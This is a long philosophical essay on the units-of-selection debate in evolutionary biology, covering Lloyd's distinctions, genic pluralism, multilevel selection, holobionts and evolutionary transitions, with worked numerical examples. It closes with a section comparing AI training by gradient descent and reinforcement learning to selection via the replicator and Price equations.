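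Some of the dispute fits Lloyd's diagnosis very well. In 2011 the Adaptationists Andy Gardner and John Welch granted that leaving out interactions between genes could make an account of the evolutionary process "potentially quite inaccurate", but they left them out because they wanted a theory of adaptation. The inaccuracy would be a serious fault for a biologist trying to predict how fast mortality will fall in a flock of hens.

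The argument over Hamilton's rule is similar. In 2010 Martin Nowak and colleagues wrote that the rule "almost never holds", and defenders of kin selection replied that it holds very widely. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha later found three different versions of the rule in the dispute, so both sides could be right about the version they had in mind.

Other disagreements remain even when both schools ask the same question, such as when selection among groups is effective. Many Adaptationist models pool all migrants and assign them to new groups at random. If half the migrants are sparing eaters, their share in random groups of four typically differs from 50 percent by about 25 percentage points, but in random groups of 100 it differs by only about five. Large groups are then nearly identical, so selection among groups has little variation to act on. But if animals leave in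 parties and found new groups together, large groups can stay different. Field biologists can find out how a given species migrates.

The schools also disagree about cheaters, which accept help without giving any. Adaptationists have often described them as a constant threat to altruistic populations. Michael Wade and Felix Breden argued in 1981 that a cheating mutation spreads only when Hamilton's rule fails. Suppose siblings live in pairs, and each gives up one offspring to help the other have three more. Each then gains two offspring overall. A rare mutant that gives no help gives up nothing, but its sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the same mutation and giving no help either. The mutant therefore gains 1.5 offspring on average, fewer than the helpers. If the help added only 1.5 offspring, helpers would gain 0.5 and mutants 0.75, so cheating would spread.

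According to the encyclopedia, Emily Jones and colleagues re-examined the best-known reports of cheaters in 2015 and found very little evidence from fitness data that any of them met the definition. Those reports concerned partnerships between species, so they do not directly test a claim about siblings. They still show that fitness data would settle whether cheating increases the cheater's fitness, regardless of what anyone means by a unit.

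The hardest disagreement is over whether the two schools' models are equivalent. Many Adaptationists say that any case of group selection is also a case of kin selection, and that biologists may use whichever model is more convenient. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) quotes Birch and Okasha's judgment that most social evolution researchers appear to accept the equivalence, since biologists can compute changes in gene frequency correctly with either approach. Lloyd rejects the equivalence, partly because she thinks the usual arguments for it leave out how populations change from one generation to the next.

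Lloyd is in the minority here, and her encyclopedia entry clearly favors the Evolutionary Change school, so her charge that Adaptationists misunderstand the models comes from one side of the dispute. Still, we need mathematics to tell whether a particular kin selection model gives the same results as a particular group selection model, and measurements to tell whether both fit a real population, so neither question is a matter of convention. The choice between the models might seem to be merely a choice of description only if they give the same results and both fit the population.

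### Sickle-cell anemia from the gene's side

Sterelny and Kitcher argued in 1988 that a description in terms of genes is always available, often alongside equally good ones at other levels, and that none of them is the real causal story. Unlike Dawkins, they were talking about interactors, and they claimed that a gene can always count as one if "environment" is defined broadly enough.

One of their examples was sickle-cell anemia. The usual allele for hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is A. A person with two copies of the alternative allele, S, has sickle-cell anemia, while a person with one of each (AS) has some protection against malaria. Where malaria is common, people with AS therefore do best.

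Suppose the fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. For simplicity, treat these as chances of surviving to adulthood, and assume that people mate at random and that all survivors have equally many children. Selection then leaves the frequency of S unchanged when it is 1/9, as a group of 810 newborns illustrates:

| Genotype | Newborns | Chance of surviving | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 640 | 0.9 | 576 |
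| AS | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| SS | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

S makes up 180 of the newborns' 1,620 alleles and 164 of the adults' 1,476, which is 1/9 in both cases. This proportion equals the disadvantage of AA, 0.1, divided by the sum of the disadvantages of AA and SS, 0.9. If the proportion of S is above or below 1/9, selection moves it back toward that value.

In the ordinary description, selection acts on people with different pairs of alleles. Sterelny and Kitcher instead treat the other allele in the same person as part of an allele's environment. Next to an S, an A has a fitness of 1 and another S has a fitness of 0.2, so A does better. Next to an A, another A has a fitness of 0.9 and an S has a fitness of 1, so S does better. When S makes up 1/9 of the alleles and people mate at random, any allele has a 1/9 chance of being next to an S. The average fitnesses are then:

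average fitness of A = (8/9 × 0.9) + (1/9 × 1) = 0.911

average fitness of S = (8/9 × 1) + (1/9 × 0.2) = 0.911

Neither allele has an advantage, so the frequency of S again stays at 1/9. This description explains the outcome in terms of alleles in two kinds of environment, without referring to selection among people.

### Has the interactor only changed its name?

In 2005 Lloyd replied that Sterelny and Kitcher had only renamed the interactor. The numbers 0.9, 1 and 0.2 are the survival rates of people with each genotype. To find the fitness of an S next to an A, a biologist has to find out how well people with AS survive. The genic account describes the usual account's interactor as part of the environment, but uses the same numbers.

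Lloyd found the same pattern in Waters's treatment of the *t* allele in mice. Waters computes an allele's fitness by averaging over its environments, which include the allele it is paired with, the sex of the mouse and the kind of breeding group the mouse lives in. Lloyd asked how Waters knew that the breeding group mattered, which Lewontin had found out by treating groups as interactors.

Waters also suggested that biologists could find the relevant environments with a statistical criterion that Lloyd had proposed for finding interactors. Sterelny and Kitcher suggested a different criterion, from Brandon. Philosophers disagree about which criterion identifies interactors correctly, so anyone who adopts one takes a side in the debate that these three self-described pluralists had dismissed as quibbling.

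Waters had answered part of this charge in 1991. He agreed that an S gene paired with an A gene has the same fitness value as a person with AS, but denied that the two values measure the same thing. One measures how well a single gene does in a particular genetic environment, and the other how well a pair of genes does in an environment that includes neither of them. He also agreed that biologists still have to discover the facts. Whether female mice get stuck in groups of sterile males, he wrote, is "as much an issue for the genic selectionist" as for anyone else. In his view, once biologists know the facts, they can describe them either as selection at several levels or as several genic processes in different environments. He saw no reason to think that the genic description gets the causes wrong.

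Lloyd is right that the pluralists cannot avoid research on interactors. But how a biologist arrived at a description does not show whether it is true. Someone who learned from Lewontin that groups die out could still describe their effect on alleles accurately.

Lloyd's stronger argument, which she credits to Lewontin, is that allele frequencies alone do not determine what happens next, because the outcome also depends on how the alleles are paired. Suppose S again makes up 1/9 of the alleles among 810 newborns, but relatives often have children together, so that 660 newborns are AA, 120 are AS and 30 are SS. Of these, 594, 120 and 6 survive to adulthood. S now makes up 132 of the adults' 1,440 alleles, so its frequency falls from 11.1 percent to 9.2 percent instead of staying the same. A biologist who knew only the allele frequency and the three fitnesses could not have predicted this.

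A pluralist can answer that the pairing is one more fact about the allele's environment. With this much inbreeding, an S is paired with another S a third of the time, so its average fitness is 0.733, compared with 0.908 for A. These averages correctly predict the fall in S, but the pluralist had to count genotypes to obtain them.

Models of genotypes also depend on information about alleles, because to predict the next generation's genotypes, a biologist has to work out which alleles go into the eggs and sperm. Lloyd acknowledges this and concludes that an adequate model needs information from both levels. This is a good objection to the view that genic models can stand alone. It is a weaker objection to Waters, because if an account at either level needs information from the other, that need does not show that the account is wrong about the causes.

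Sterelny and Kitcher's further claim, that there are no targets of selection, is harder to defend. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out that if interactors did not exist, the genic account would be better than its rivals, not merely equal to them. Sterelny and Kitcher could make the weaker claim that no target is privileged, but then an account that treats organisms as interactors is as good as one that treats genes as interactors.

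Mixed questions explain only a small part of this dispute. Lloyd found that Sterelny and Kitcher had supported a claim about interactors with arguments that Dawkins made about replicators and beneficiaries. But the sickle-cell example still works without those arguments, so Lloyd had to answer it with a different objection, that the genic account depends on information from higher levels. She also conceded that accounts at different levels can both describe the causes correctly in a few cases, where genes have effects beyond the body that carries them, as with a beaver's dam.

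### Disagreement about interactors alone

The same problem arises among philosophers who ask only about interactors. Suppose two herds each have 100 deer. In the first, 80 deer eat sparingly and the rest eat greedily. In the second, only 20 eat sparingly. A sparing deer leaves 1 + 5*p* fawns and a greedy one leaves 2 + 5*p*, where *p* is the fraction of the herd that eats sparingly. Fawns eat the way their parents do.

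| Deer | Number | Fawns each | Total fawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing, first herd | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Greedy, first herd | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Sparing, second herd | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Greedy, second herd | 80 | 3 | 240 |

The share of sparing animals falls from 80 to 77 percent in the first herd and from 20 to 14 percent in the second. But the first herd produces so many more fawns that the share in the whole population rises from 50 to 55 percent.

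Across both herds, sparing deer leave an average of 4.4 fawns and greedy deer 3.6. Sober and Wilson call it the "averaging fallacy" to conclude from these averages that restraint spread by individual selection. The averages hide two opposing processes, much as the net force on an object hides the separate forces acting on it.

Sterelny and the philosopher Paul Griffiths replied in 1999 that a careful individualist can use all four rows of the table and treat the herd as part of each deer's environment. Sparing deer do better on average because most of them live among other sparing deer. The numbers and predictions are the same as in Sober and Wilson's account, and the division into herds is still part of the explanation.

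Sober and Wilson still treat it as a fact that restraint spread because it benefited herds. They accept individualist descriptions as other ways of looking at group selection, but not as rival accounts of the causes. Boucher argues that this is pluralism in name only, since a defender of individual selection could just as easily accept group selection as another description of what happens to individuals. On Boucher's view, anyone who thinks there is a fact about the level of selection must deny that the competing descriptions are equally correct.

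As a compromise, Sterelny and Griffiths held that ant colonies are interactors as a matter of fact, but that biologists may treat a troop of baboons as an interactor or not, as they find useful. Boucher compares this to believing that electrons really exist but that there is no fact about whether protons do. The comparison seems unfair at first, because tight integration is a matter of degree and existence is not. Boucher answers that if a baboon troop is a borderline case, that is itself a fact about the troop. This is a realist position that gives biologists no freedom to classify the troop as they like.

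The 2020 paper leaves open whether realism or pluralism is correct. In *An argument for global realism about the units of selection*, Boucher (2023) defends global realism, the view that there is always or nearly always a fact about the level at which selection acts. Boucher first gives sufficient conditions for selection at some level to be irreducible, then argues that these conditions sometimes occur in nature, so conventionalism cannot be true everywhere. Boucher then rejects the mixed position, partly because it would make selection a matter of fact in some cases and of convention in others.

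Boucher and Sober are therefore both realists, but they disagree about cases like the two herds. Their disagreement depends on a distinction that John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew in 1988. In multilevel selection 1, biologists count individuals, and a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. In multilevel selection 2, they count groups, and a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it leaves. The herds are a case of multilevel selection 1, and honeybee colonies that swarm can be a case of multilevel selection 2. Sober classifies multilevel selection 1 as group selection, while Boucher classifies it as individual selection because the fitness of the groups reduces to that of their members, the groups do not reproduce, and an account of the process need not mention them.

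The distinction between multilevel selection 1 and multilevel selection 2 is itself disputed. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* argues that they are not different kinds of process, because the equation for the second contains the equation for the first if what a group is depends on its members. If that is right, Boucher needs a further reason for treating the two so differently.

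The silent burrows, where no animal affects its partner, show why a realist might look for functional units, as Bourrat does. In the Price equation, two thirds of the change there counted as selection between pairs. If the animals had no burrows and an observer drew the pairs on a map, the observer could put one watchful and one unwatchful animal in every pair. All the pairs would then be alike, and the share counted as selection between pairs would drop to zero, though nothing about the animals had changed.

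Bourrat's remedy is to check whether the members of a group affect one another and whether the group's boundary marks the limit of those effects. Bacteria in a film resist antibiotics better than they would separately, so they affect one another. But if the film is a continuous sheet, a circle drawn on it is not a real boundary, because cells inside it also interact with cells outside. A herd of deer with a valley to itself could pass both checks. Boucher could accept the herd's boundary and still say that selection acts only on the deer, because the herd leaves no daughter herds.

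### Which disagreements vanish?

One might try to extend Lloyd's diagnosis by dividing the interactor question into whether a deer's herd affects how many fawns the deer leaves and whether herds leave daughter herds. In the example, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. Sober, Boucher and a careful individualist can all accept both answers.

They can also agree about what would happen in an experiment. Suppose someone reshuffled the deer so that both herds were half sparing. A sparing deer would then leave 3.5 fawns and a greedy one 4.5, and the sparing share would fall from 50 to 44 percent. Sober would say this happened because the reshuffling had removed selection between herds, while the individualist would say it happened because sparing deer had lost their better environment. Since both expect the same result, it would not be evidence for one view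 over the other.

For cases like this, the conventionalist has a good argument that does not depend on mixing questions. Both sides ask what was selected, accept the same causes and make the same predictions. A realist can still hold that one description is closer to the truth, but needs to explain why. Boucher's three reasons are the most specific attempt to do so, though a defender of group selection could accept all three as facts about the herds and deny that group selection requires groups to reproduce.

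Lloyd's diagnosis settles the dispute over whether the gene or the organism is "the" unit of selection, and the complaint that one school's models fail to answer the other school's question. It leaves open disputes about migration, cheating and the make-up of groups, but these are factual disputes and do not support conventionalism. It also cannot show that there is a fact about the level of selection in every case where groups affect their members without reproducing.

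Boucher reports that, according to Okasha, biologists can redescribe multilevel selection 1 in terms of individuals but cannot do the same for multilevel selection 2. Among honeybee colonies that swarm, for example, two populations with the same number of bees can have different numbers of colonies, so a biologist who counted only bees would not know which colonies had left more daughter colonies. When a colony's success means the number of colonies it leaves, a description that covers only bees omits a fact about colonies, so the choice of unit is more than a choice of description.

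## Are these different kinds of unit, or parts of one?

Lloyd's diagnosis depends on "unit of selection" having several meanings. Some philosophers accept many of her distinctions but think the phrase has only one meaning. A honeybee colony, for example, faces raiders as a whole and splits into daughter colonies. Lloyd would say it fills two roles, interactor and reproducer, and is a unit in two senses. Her opponents would say it is one unit that does two things, and that anything must do both to be a unit.

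Suárez and Lloyd call their own side of this dispute the disambiguating project and the other side the unitary project. Supporters of the disambiguating project think "unit of selection" stands for at least three concepts: the interactor, the owner of adaptations, and whatever accounts for heredity. Supporters of the unitary project agree that biologists argue about units, but they think the arguments are about the facts or about how best to define a single concept.

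Both projects build on Lewontin's three conditions. Lewontin looked for entities that vary, differ in fitness and pass their fitness on, and he expected the same entity to do all three. Suárez and Lloyd say they make his conditions more specific rather than reject them. In their version, the interactor varies and differs in fitness, but something else may account for heredity.

### Darwinian individuals

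The best-known unitary account is in Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He wrote that questions about the unit of selection "are not ambiguous", because the units are the members of a Darwinian population, which he calls Darwinian individuals. A Darwinian population is a collection of things that affect one another, vary, reproduce at different rates, and have offspring that resemble them at least slightly. A herd of deer is a Darwinian individual only if there are parent herds and daughter herds.

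This account depends heavily on what counts as reproduction. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits in two, we could say that the herd has reproduced, or that only the buffalo have. But someone who says that only the buffalo have reproduced has to explain why a human birth is not just cells reproducing and arranging themselves.

Godfrey-Smith answers that collectives reproduce to different degrees, which he measures on three scales. The first is how narrow a bottleneck each new collective starts from, with a single cell being a narrow one. The second is how far some of its parts are specialized for reproduction, and the third is how integrated it is. Humans score high on all three scales, and buffalo herds score low.

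The bottleneck gives selection among groups much more variation to act on. If cells form groups of 100 at random, on average only a hundredth of the variation among cells lies between groups, and the rest is within them. If each group grows from one cell, all of the variation lies between groups, apart from new mutations.

Hull introduced the interactor to complement the replicator. Godfrey-Smith, who had already argued that selection can happen without replicators, concluded that without them there was no reason to assign separate roles to two entities.

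Suárez and Lloyd reply that Godfrey-Smith still distinguishes selection from heritability, so he must implicitly accept that there are separate questions about them. But having separate questions does little to show that there are separate kinds of unit. A driver has to be able to see and to steer, and we can test the two abilities separately, but people who can see and people who can steer are not two kinds of driver. Godfrey-Smith can likewise study fitness and heredity separately while requiring a unit to have both.

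### Could interactors be the only units?

Boucher's 2024 *Review of Javier Suárez and Elisabeth A. Lloyd, Units of Selection* makes a more general version of this point. We can accept that replicators, interactors and owners of adaptations are different and still call only one of them a unit of selection. Gould reserved the term for interactors, because their interactions with the environment drive selection. On that view, an allele is a unit only in unusual cases like the *t* allele, which is itself an interactor among the sperm. Dawkins at one point reserved the term for replicators. Boucher endorses neither choice, but says Suárez and Lloyd need a further argument to rule them out.

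Their book came out the year before the review, so they could not answer the review directly in it. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lloyd says she does not try to decide which question deserves to be "the" units question in every context. She could therefore accept Boucher's point and keep her four questions.

The book's claim that "unit of selection" has several meanings is partly a claim about how people use the phrase, and the evidence on usage favors Suárez and Lloyd. Dawkins and Gould meant different things by it, and others would not accept a group as a unit unless it had adaptations. Boucher's objection is more effective against the view that biologists should keep using one phrase for all these meanings.

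Boucher also objects that owners of adaptations are a subset of interactors, so counting them as a second type of unit is misleading. Boucher compares them to dogs and mammals, which "are not really 'two types of animals'". Lloyd's own entry partly supports this objection, because it describes the owner as acting as an interactor through its engineered traits.

In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto denies that an owner has to be an interactor. An adaptation shows that selection acted in the past, but selection may since have stopped. If all the deer in a population now have equally long legs, leg length no longer affects which deer survive, but the deer still own the adaptation. Boucher could accept this and say that owners are a subset of past and present interactors.

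Prieto goes further and allows an adaptation to appear at a level where selection never acted. That conflicts with Williams' Principle, which requires selection at the same level as the adaptation. Anyone who accepts the principle should therefore accept a version of Boucher's claim that includes past interactors. Lloyd's main warning still holds, because finding that herds are interactors is not enough to show that they have adaptations, just as finding a mammal is not enough to show that we have found a dog, even if every dog is a mammal.

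Boucher's last argument is that the unitary project is simpler because it needs only one kind of unit. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because Godfrey-Smith's units can still differ in many ways. Besides his three scales for reproduction, he uses five more, including the fidelity of inheritance and the amount of variation, to separate clear Darwinian populations from marginal ones. Boucher leaves open whether simplicity outweighs the research questions that the disambiguating project makes easier to see.

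### Ants, squid and their partners

The two projects give different answers about partnerships between species. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies, discusses acacia trees that grow hollow structures in which ants live. The ants guard the trees, some of which also feed the ants. Sterelny argued that a tree and its ants are an adapted whole, although the whole does not reproduce. The trees and ants reproduce separately, and a young tree usually gets its ants from somewhere other than its parent. The combination is easy to describe as an interactor but is at best a marginal Darwinian individual.

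A host together with its microbes is called a holobiont. Researchers first claimed in 2008 that holobionts are units of selection, but they did not say in which sense. The bobtail squid and its light-producing bacteria are a useful test, because each young squid takes in about six to twelve bacterial cells from the sea. Lloyd's questions have several answers here:

- The replicators are the genes of the squid and of the bacteria.
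- The squid and the bacteria are separate reproducers. The combination is not a reproducer, but it can count as a reconstitutor because it forms again in every generation.
- The interactor is the combination, if the light it produces affects how well the partners survive and reproduce.
- The owner could be the combination or each partner separately. The squid can own its light organ even if the combination owns nothing.
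- Dawkins would say that the long-run beneficiaries are the genes on each side.

The answer is different for other holobionts. Termites pass gut microbes from one generation to the next, so a termite and its microbes come closer to reproducing together. The usual definition of a holobiont also includes harmless and harmful microbes, but if a microbe makes no difference to its host, there is no reason to call the pair an interactor. Sometimes only one partner has adapted to the other, and some philosophers call this combination a demibiont.

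The squid is a hard case for the unitary project because the combination of squid and bacteria seems well adapted but has no parent combination. Godfrey-Smith gave what he called a co-evolutionary explanation, with two separate processes of selection. Squid and bacteria each evolve in an environment that contains the other. Together these processes can make a new combination appear and become common, even though the combination never reproduces.

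Suppose that 400 young squid hatch. Half have alleles for a good light organ, and half of the squid with each kind of organ happen to take in a bright strain of bacteria instead of a dim one. Squid with both advantages have a 60 percent chance of surviving, and all the others have a 20 percent chance:

| Light organ | Bacteria | Young squid | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bright | 100 | 60 |
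| Good | Dim | 100 | 20 |
| Poor | Bright | 100 | 20 |
| Poor | Dim | 100 | 20 |

Of the 120 survivors, 80 have good organs and 80 have bright bacteria, so each share has risen from 50 to 67 percent. Suppose also that young squid inherit their parents' type of organ and that bacteria from the survivors restock the sea. In the next generation, about 44 percent of the young squid will have both advantages, up from 25 percent. If the young had received their bacteria directly from their parents, the figure would have been 50 percent. The good combination therefore spreads even though squid and bacteria don't reproduce as a unit, but it would spread faster if they did.

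Godfrey-Smith's explanation therefore works. But the survival rates also depend on the combination of partners, since bright bacteria help only a squid with a good organ. Lloyd can call the combination the interactor, Godfrey-Smith can call each partner part of the other's environment, and both would predict the same numbers. But in his replies in Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith maintained that only things that reproduce can be units. Lloyd answers in her entry that this conclusion depends on merging the interactor with the reproducer, so it will not persuade anyone who keeps them separate.

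Other critics of holobionts also make the factual claim that partnerships are unstable unless hosts pass their microbes directly to their offspring. Otherwise, they argue, microbes that take benefits without returning any would spread. According to Lloyd's entry, models from community genetics, which follow how genes in one species affect the fitness of another, show that cooperation can evolve even when this transmission is incomplete. The models are evidence against a general requirement for complete transmission, but they cannot show that any particular host and its microbes are an interactor.

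Skillings argues that most holobionts are more like ecological communities than organisms, and that they are not units of selection, except perhaps in rare cases. By contrast, *Are Physiological Individuals Evolutionary Individuals* argues that holobionts can meet all of Lewontin's conditions, because the immune system controls which microbes belong and hosts can pass on features of their immune systems. If so, some holobionts could be units even on a unitary view. According to Douglas and Inkpen, defenders of the holobiont concept have mainly replied to critics that it gives a more realistic picture of how a host's body works, whatever its place in evolution. That may be a good reason to keep the word "holobiont", but it does not show that holobionts are units of selection.

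### The song and the singers

Microbes raise a further problem, because the species in a partnership can change while what they do together stays much the same. In 2011 Burke and colleagues found that the bacteria living on different specimens of the same seaweed were only 15 percent similar in species but 70 percent similar in what their genes enabled them to do.

Such cases led the biologist W. Ford Doolittle and the philosopher Austin Booth to look for a different unit. In their 2017 proposal, "it's the song, not the singer", the singers are the organisms and the song is the pattern of interactions among them. One microbe might break down a food and release a waste product that a second microbe uses. If another species replaces the second microbe and uses the same waste, the song continues with a new singer. Songs can vary, for example by gaining a chemical step, and some variants recur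 more often than others. Doolittle and Booth concluded that natural selection can act on the songs.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes reproduction from reconstruction. Hearts recur in every generation because bodies rebuild them, but no heart is the parent of another. A song could recur in the same way without being a unit of selection. Doolittle and Booth reply that earlier performances help cause later ones. While a song goes on, it supports microbes that can perform its parts, so plenty are available to restart it when conditions are right again.

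This is a reasonable account of why a song persists, but selection among songs also requires that differences between them affect which version recurs later. Suppose one gut community has a chemical step that another lacks. The extra step can spread only if microbes with the genes for it spread, as Doolittle and Booth accept, so a biologist could follow those genes instead of the song. Following the song is more useful when many unrelated species can perform the same step, because following any one species would then miss what stays the same.

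Doolittle and Booth used Hull's two roles, though they said they did not generally favor them. In their model, holobionts are the interactors, and the replicators are "abstract functional relationships, not cell lineages". Lloyd says in her entry that they were agreeing with her scheme while denying it. Doolittle has since largely confirmed this, describing the proposal as an extension of the gene's-eye view that Dawkins and Hull developed. The proposal was one of three ways he suggested of making Darwinian sense of Gaia, James Lovelock's idea that life helps to keep the Earth habitable. Gaia does not reproduce, or, as Godfrey-Smith might put it, has "too many parents". The other two were to let selection work through differences in persistence, and to count the relation of part to whole as a form of reproduction. Both would loosen Lewontin's conditions instead of dividing them between Hull's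 two roles.

### When the roles themselves evolve

A partnership can become more like a single organism over time. Godfrey-Smith imagined acacia ants that find and protect the young of their own tree and later send part of their colony to live on them. The tree and ants would then begin to have offspring together. One real ant species instead removes nearly all of its tree's side buds except those near its nests, which effectively sterilizes the tree.

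Biologists call the origin of a new kind of reproducing whole an evolutionary transition in individuality. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wrote that in these transitions, things that could once replicate independently become able to replicate only as parts of something larger. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Philosophy of Biology*, gives as examples the multicellular organism, the ant colony and the eukaryotic cell, which is the complex cell found in animals and plants. The energy-producing parts of the eukaryotic cell descend from bacteria that once lived freely.

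Prieto describes an idealized transition from single cells to a multicellular organism in five stages, drawing on Suárez and Lloyd's account:

| Stage | Single cells | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cells live alone | Fill all three roles | Does not exist |
| 2. Cells form a recurring pattern | Fill all three roles | Is a reconstitutor |
| 3. Cells affect one another's fitness | Still reproduce independently | Becomes an interactor |
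| 4. Some cells specialize in reproduction | Mostly depend on the group to reproduce | Also becomes an owner and a reproducer |
| 5. The group is a well-integrated organism | May keep weaker roles | Fills all three roles |

Real transitions need not follow this order. The table still shows why Suárez and Lloyd think their roles are useful here, since biologists can use them to describe what a group has gained at each stage. They complain that the unitary project models selection in general on the last stage, where one entity fills every role.

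In Godfrey-Smith's account of the same history, groups go from marginal to clear Darwinian individuals, while cells become "de-Darwinized", meaning that selection among them has less and less effect. Dennett explains (in Dennett and colleagues) that the cells of a body no longer compete as their free-living ancestors did, except in cancer. However well a liver cell divides, it leaves no descendants in the next generation because it is in the wrong place.

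The two accounts differ most over the third stage, where groups affect which cells survive but do not yet leave daughter groups. Suárez and Lloyd count the group as a unit in one sense even at this stage. This helps explain the next stage, because selection among groups can favor changes that let groups reproduce. If groups had to reproduce reliably before selection could act on them, it would be hard to see how such selection could have produced that reliability. Godfrey-Smith can answer that his standard for reproduction is permissive enough to count a clump of cells that breaks in two as a marginal case, which selection can improve on.

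Boucher avoids the difficulty differently, by treating the cells as the interactors at this stage. The review cites an earlier version of Lloyd's encyclopedia entry, which says that the lower-level entities are the interactors under multilevel selection 1. In the revised entry, this statement appears in a summary of Okasha's analysis, so it may not be Lloyd's own view. It is hard to reconcile with her use of contextual analysis, which can identify a group as an interactor even if it leaves no daughter groups.

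Evolutionary transitions are also a challenge for Lloyd's scheme. Griesemer warned that listing functional roles may be enough for studying today's units at fixed levels, but that explaining how new levels arise requires a different approach. Replicators with an elaborate copying system, for example, are products of evolution. He introduced the reproducer partly for this reason, because a simple group can make new groups from its own material before it evolves such a system. Lloyd adopted the concept, but a list of roles still does not explain how a group comes to fill them. To explain that, biologists need a history of the changes and evidence that selection favored them.

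### Must a unit be an individual?

Hull thought that selection could act only on individuals, and the terms "Darwinian individual" and "transition in individuality" suggest the same, but Prieto disagrees. He defines an individual as having unity (its parts hold together within a boundary), identity (it is distinct from other things and persists through change) and autonomy (it exists in its own right and not merely as part of something else). All three come in degrees.

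Prieto then asks how much identity, unity and autonomy each role requires. A replicator needs identity, because its structure has to persist through copying, but it can be a stretch of DNA with no clear boundary and no independent existence. An interactor needs only enough unity for its parts to affect one another's fitness. A reconstitutor needs almost none of the three properties. A reproducer needs a high degree of identity and some unity and autonomy. Only Okasha's agents, whose traits all serve one overall goal, have to be individuals to a high degree.

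If Prieto is right, a herd or a holobiont can be a unit of selection even if it is too loose to be an individual. To deny that it is a unit, a critic would have to show that it lacks something a particular role requires, such as a joint effect on fitness. This removes one common reason for denying that the squid and its bacteria are a unit, but not Godfrey-Smith's reason, that the combination does not reproduce. By Prieto's account, Lewontin's single kind of unit also requires hardly any individuality. A supporter of the unitary project could therefore accept the whole argument and stop calling units "individuals".

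## What plays each role when an AI model is trained?

Hull counted the multiplication of immune cells inside one body as selection, and AI researchers often describe training similarly, as selecting some behaviors over others. But "training" can refer to several processes, and the four questions have different answers for each.

### Weights, policies and runs

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts numbers inside the network called weights. A training run is one complete process of adjusting them.

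AI models are usually trained by gradient descent. A computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a toy network has a single weight of 1 and multiplies its input by that weight. For an input of 2, the right answer is 4 but the network outputs 2, so the squared error is 4. At this point the squared error falls at a rate of 8 per unit added to the weight. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to 1.4, which raises the output to 2.8 and cuts the squared error to 1.44. The new weight overwrites the old one, so no network with a weight of 1 remains to compete with the new network.

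In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A coding model might get one point for each test its program passes. The model's policy maps situations to actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training changes the weights so that rewarded actions become more probable. Developers usually pretrain language models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning.

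A single training run changes one set of weights. A developer can also search by having several runs compete and copying the winners' weights. Over a longer period, developers release a series of models. None of the sources on these processes assigns all four roles, so the assignments below are the author's own.

### A learner that copies nothing

A very simple learner shows how closely training can resemble selection. Suppose action A pays 1 and action B pays 0.5, and the learner chooses A with probability 0.2. It follows Cross's learning rule, named after the economist John G. Cross, which uses rewards between 0 and 1. The probability of the chosen action rises by the reward times the distance left to 1, and the probability of the other action falls by the same amount. If the learner chooses A, the probability of A rises by 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If it chooses B, the probability of A falls by 0.5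 × 0.2 = 0.1. On average:

change in the probability of A = (0.2 × 0.8) − (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.08

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how the mix of strategies in a population changes, has an equation for the share of one type, called the replicator equation:

change in share = share × (payoff of the type − average payoff)

If 20 percent of a population are type A and the rest are type B, the average payoff is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. The share of A changes by 0.2 × (1 − 0.6), which is again 0.08.

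*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) describes a population that fits the equation because its members copy one another. Each individual picks another at random and adopts its type with a probability equal to the other's payoff. Suppose 200 individuals are type A, with a payoff of 1, and 800 are type B, with a payoff of 0.5. About 800 × 0.2 × 1 = 160 switch from B to A, and about 200 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 80 switch from A to B, so type A gains about 80 individuals, or 0.08 of the population. The single learner changes by the same amount on average, without copying anyone.

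The match is exact only on average. After one choice, the learner's probability of choosing A is either 1 or 0.1, with an expected value of 0.28. If it is 1, the learner never tries B again. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a version of the rule with a learning rate, which makes each step smaller. At a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of A rises by 0.008 or falls by 0.001, and the effects of chance largely average out over many steps.

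Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed that under certain conditions the learning process follows the replicator equation as the steps become vanishingly small. When those conditions fail, an effect called probability matching also influences the outcome. They presented their result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

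Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared a biological model, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm. All three follow the replicator equation when steps are vanishingly small, but with steps of ordinary size they can behave very differently, even in games with two players and two strategies.

The replicator equation describes how proportions change. It can apply to a probability of 0.2, even though that isn't a fifth of any population, so despite the equation's name, a system can follow it without containing replicators.

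### Is there a hidden population in a run?

The resemblance extends to gradient descent. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a general formula for improvement from the Price equation. The formula's main term multiplies a slope, which gives the direction of improvement, by a quantity that sets how far to move.

The herd of 50 fast and 50 slow deer fits this formula. Fast deer left three fawns and slow deer two, so relative to the average of 2.5 their fitnesses were 1.2 and 0.8. If fast counts as 1 and slow as 0, the slope is the difference between these fitnesses, 0.4, and the variance in speed is 0.25. Multiplying the two gives the rise of 0.1 in the share of fast deer. In the toy network, multiplying the slope of 8 by the step size of 0.05 gave the rise of 0.4 in the weight.

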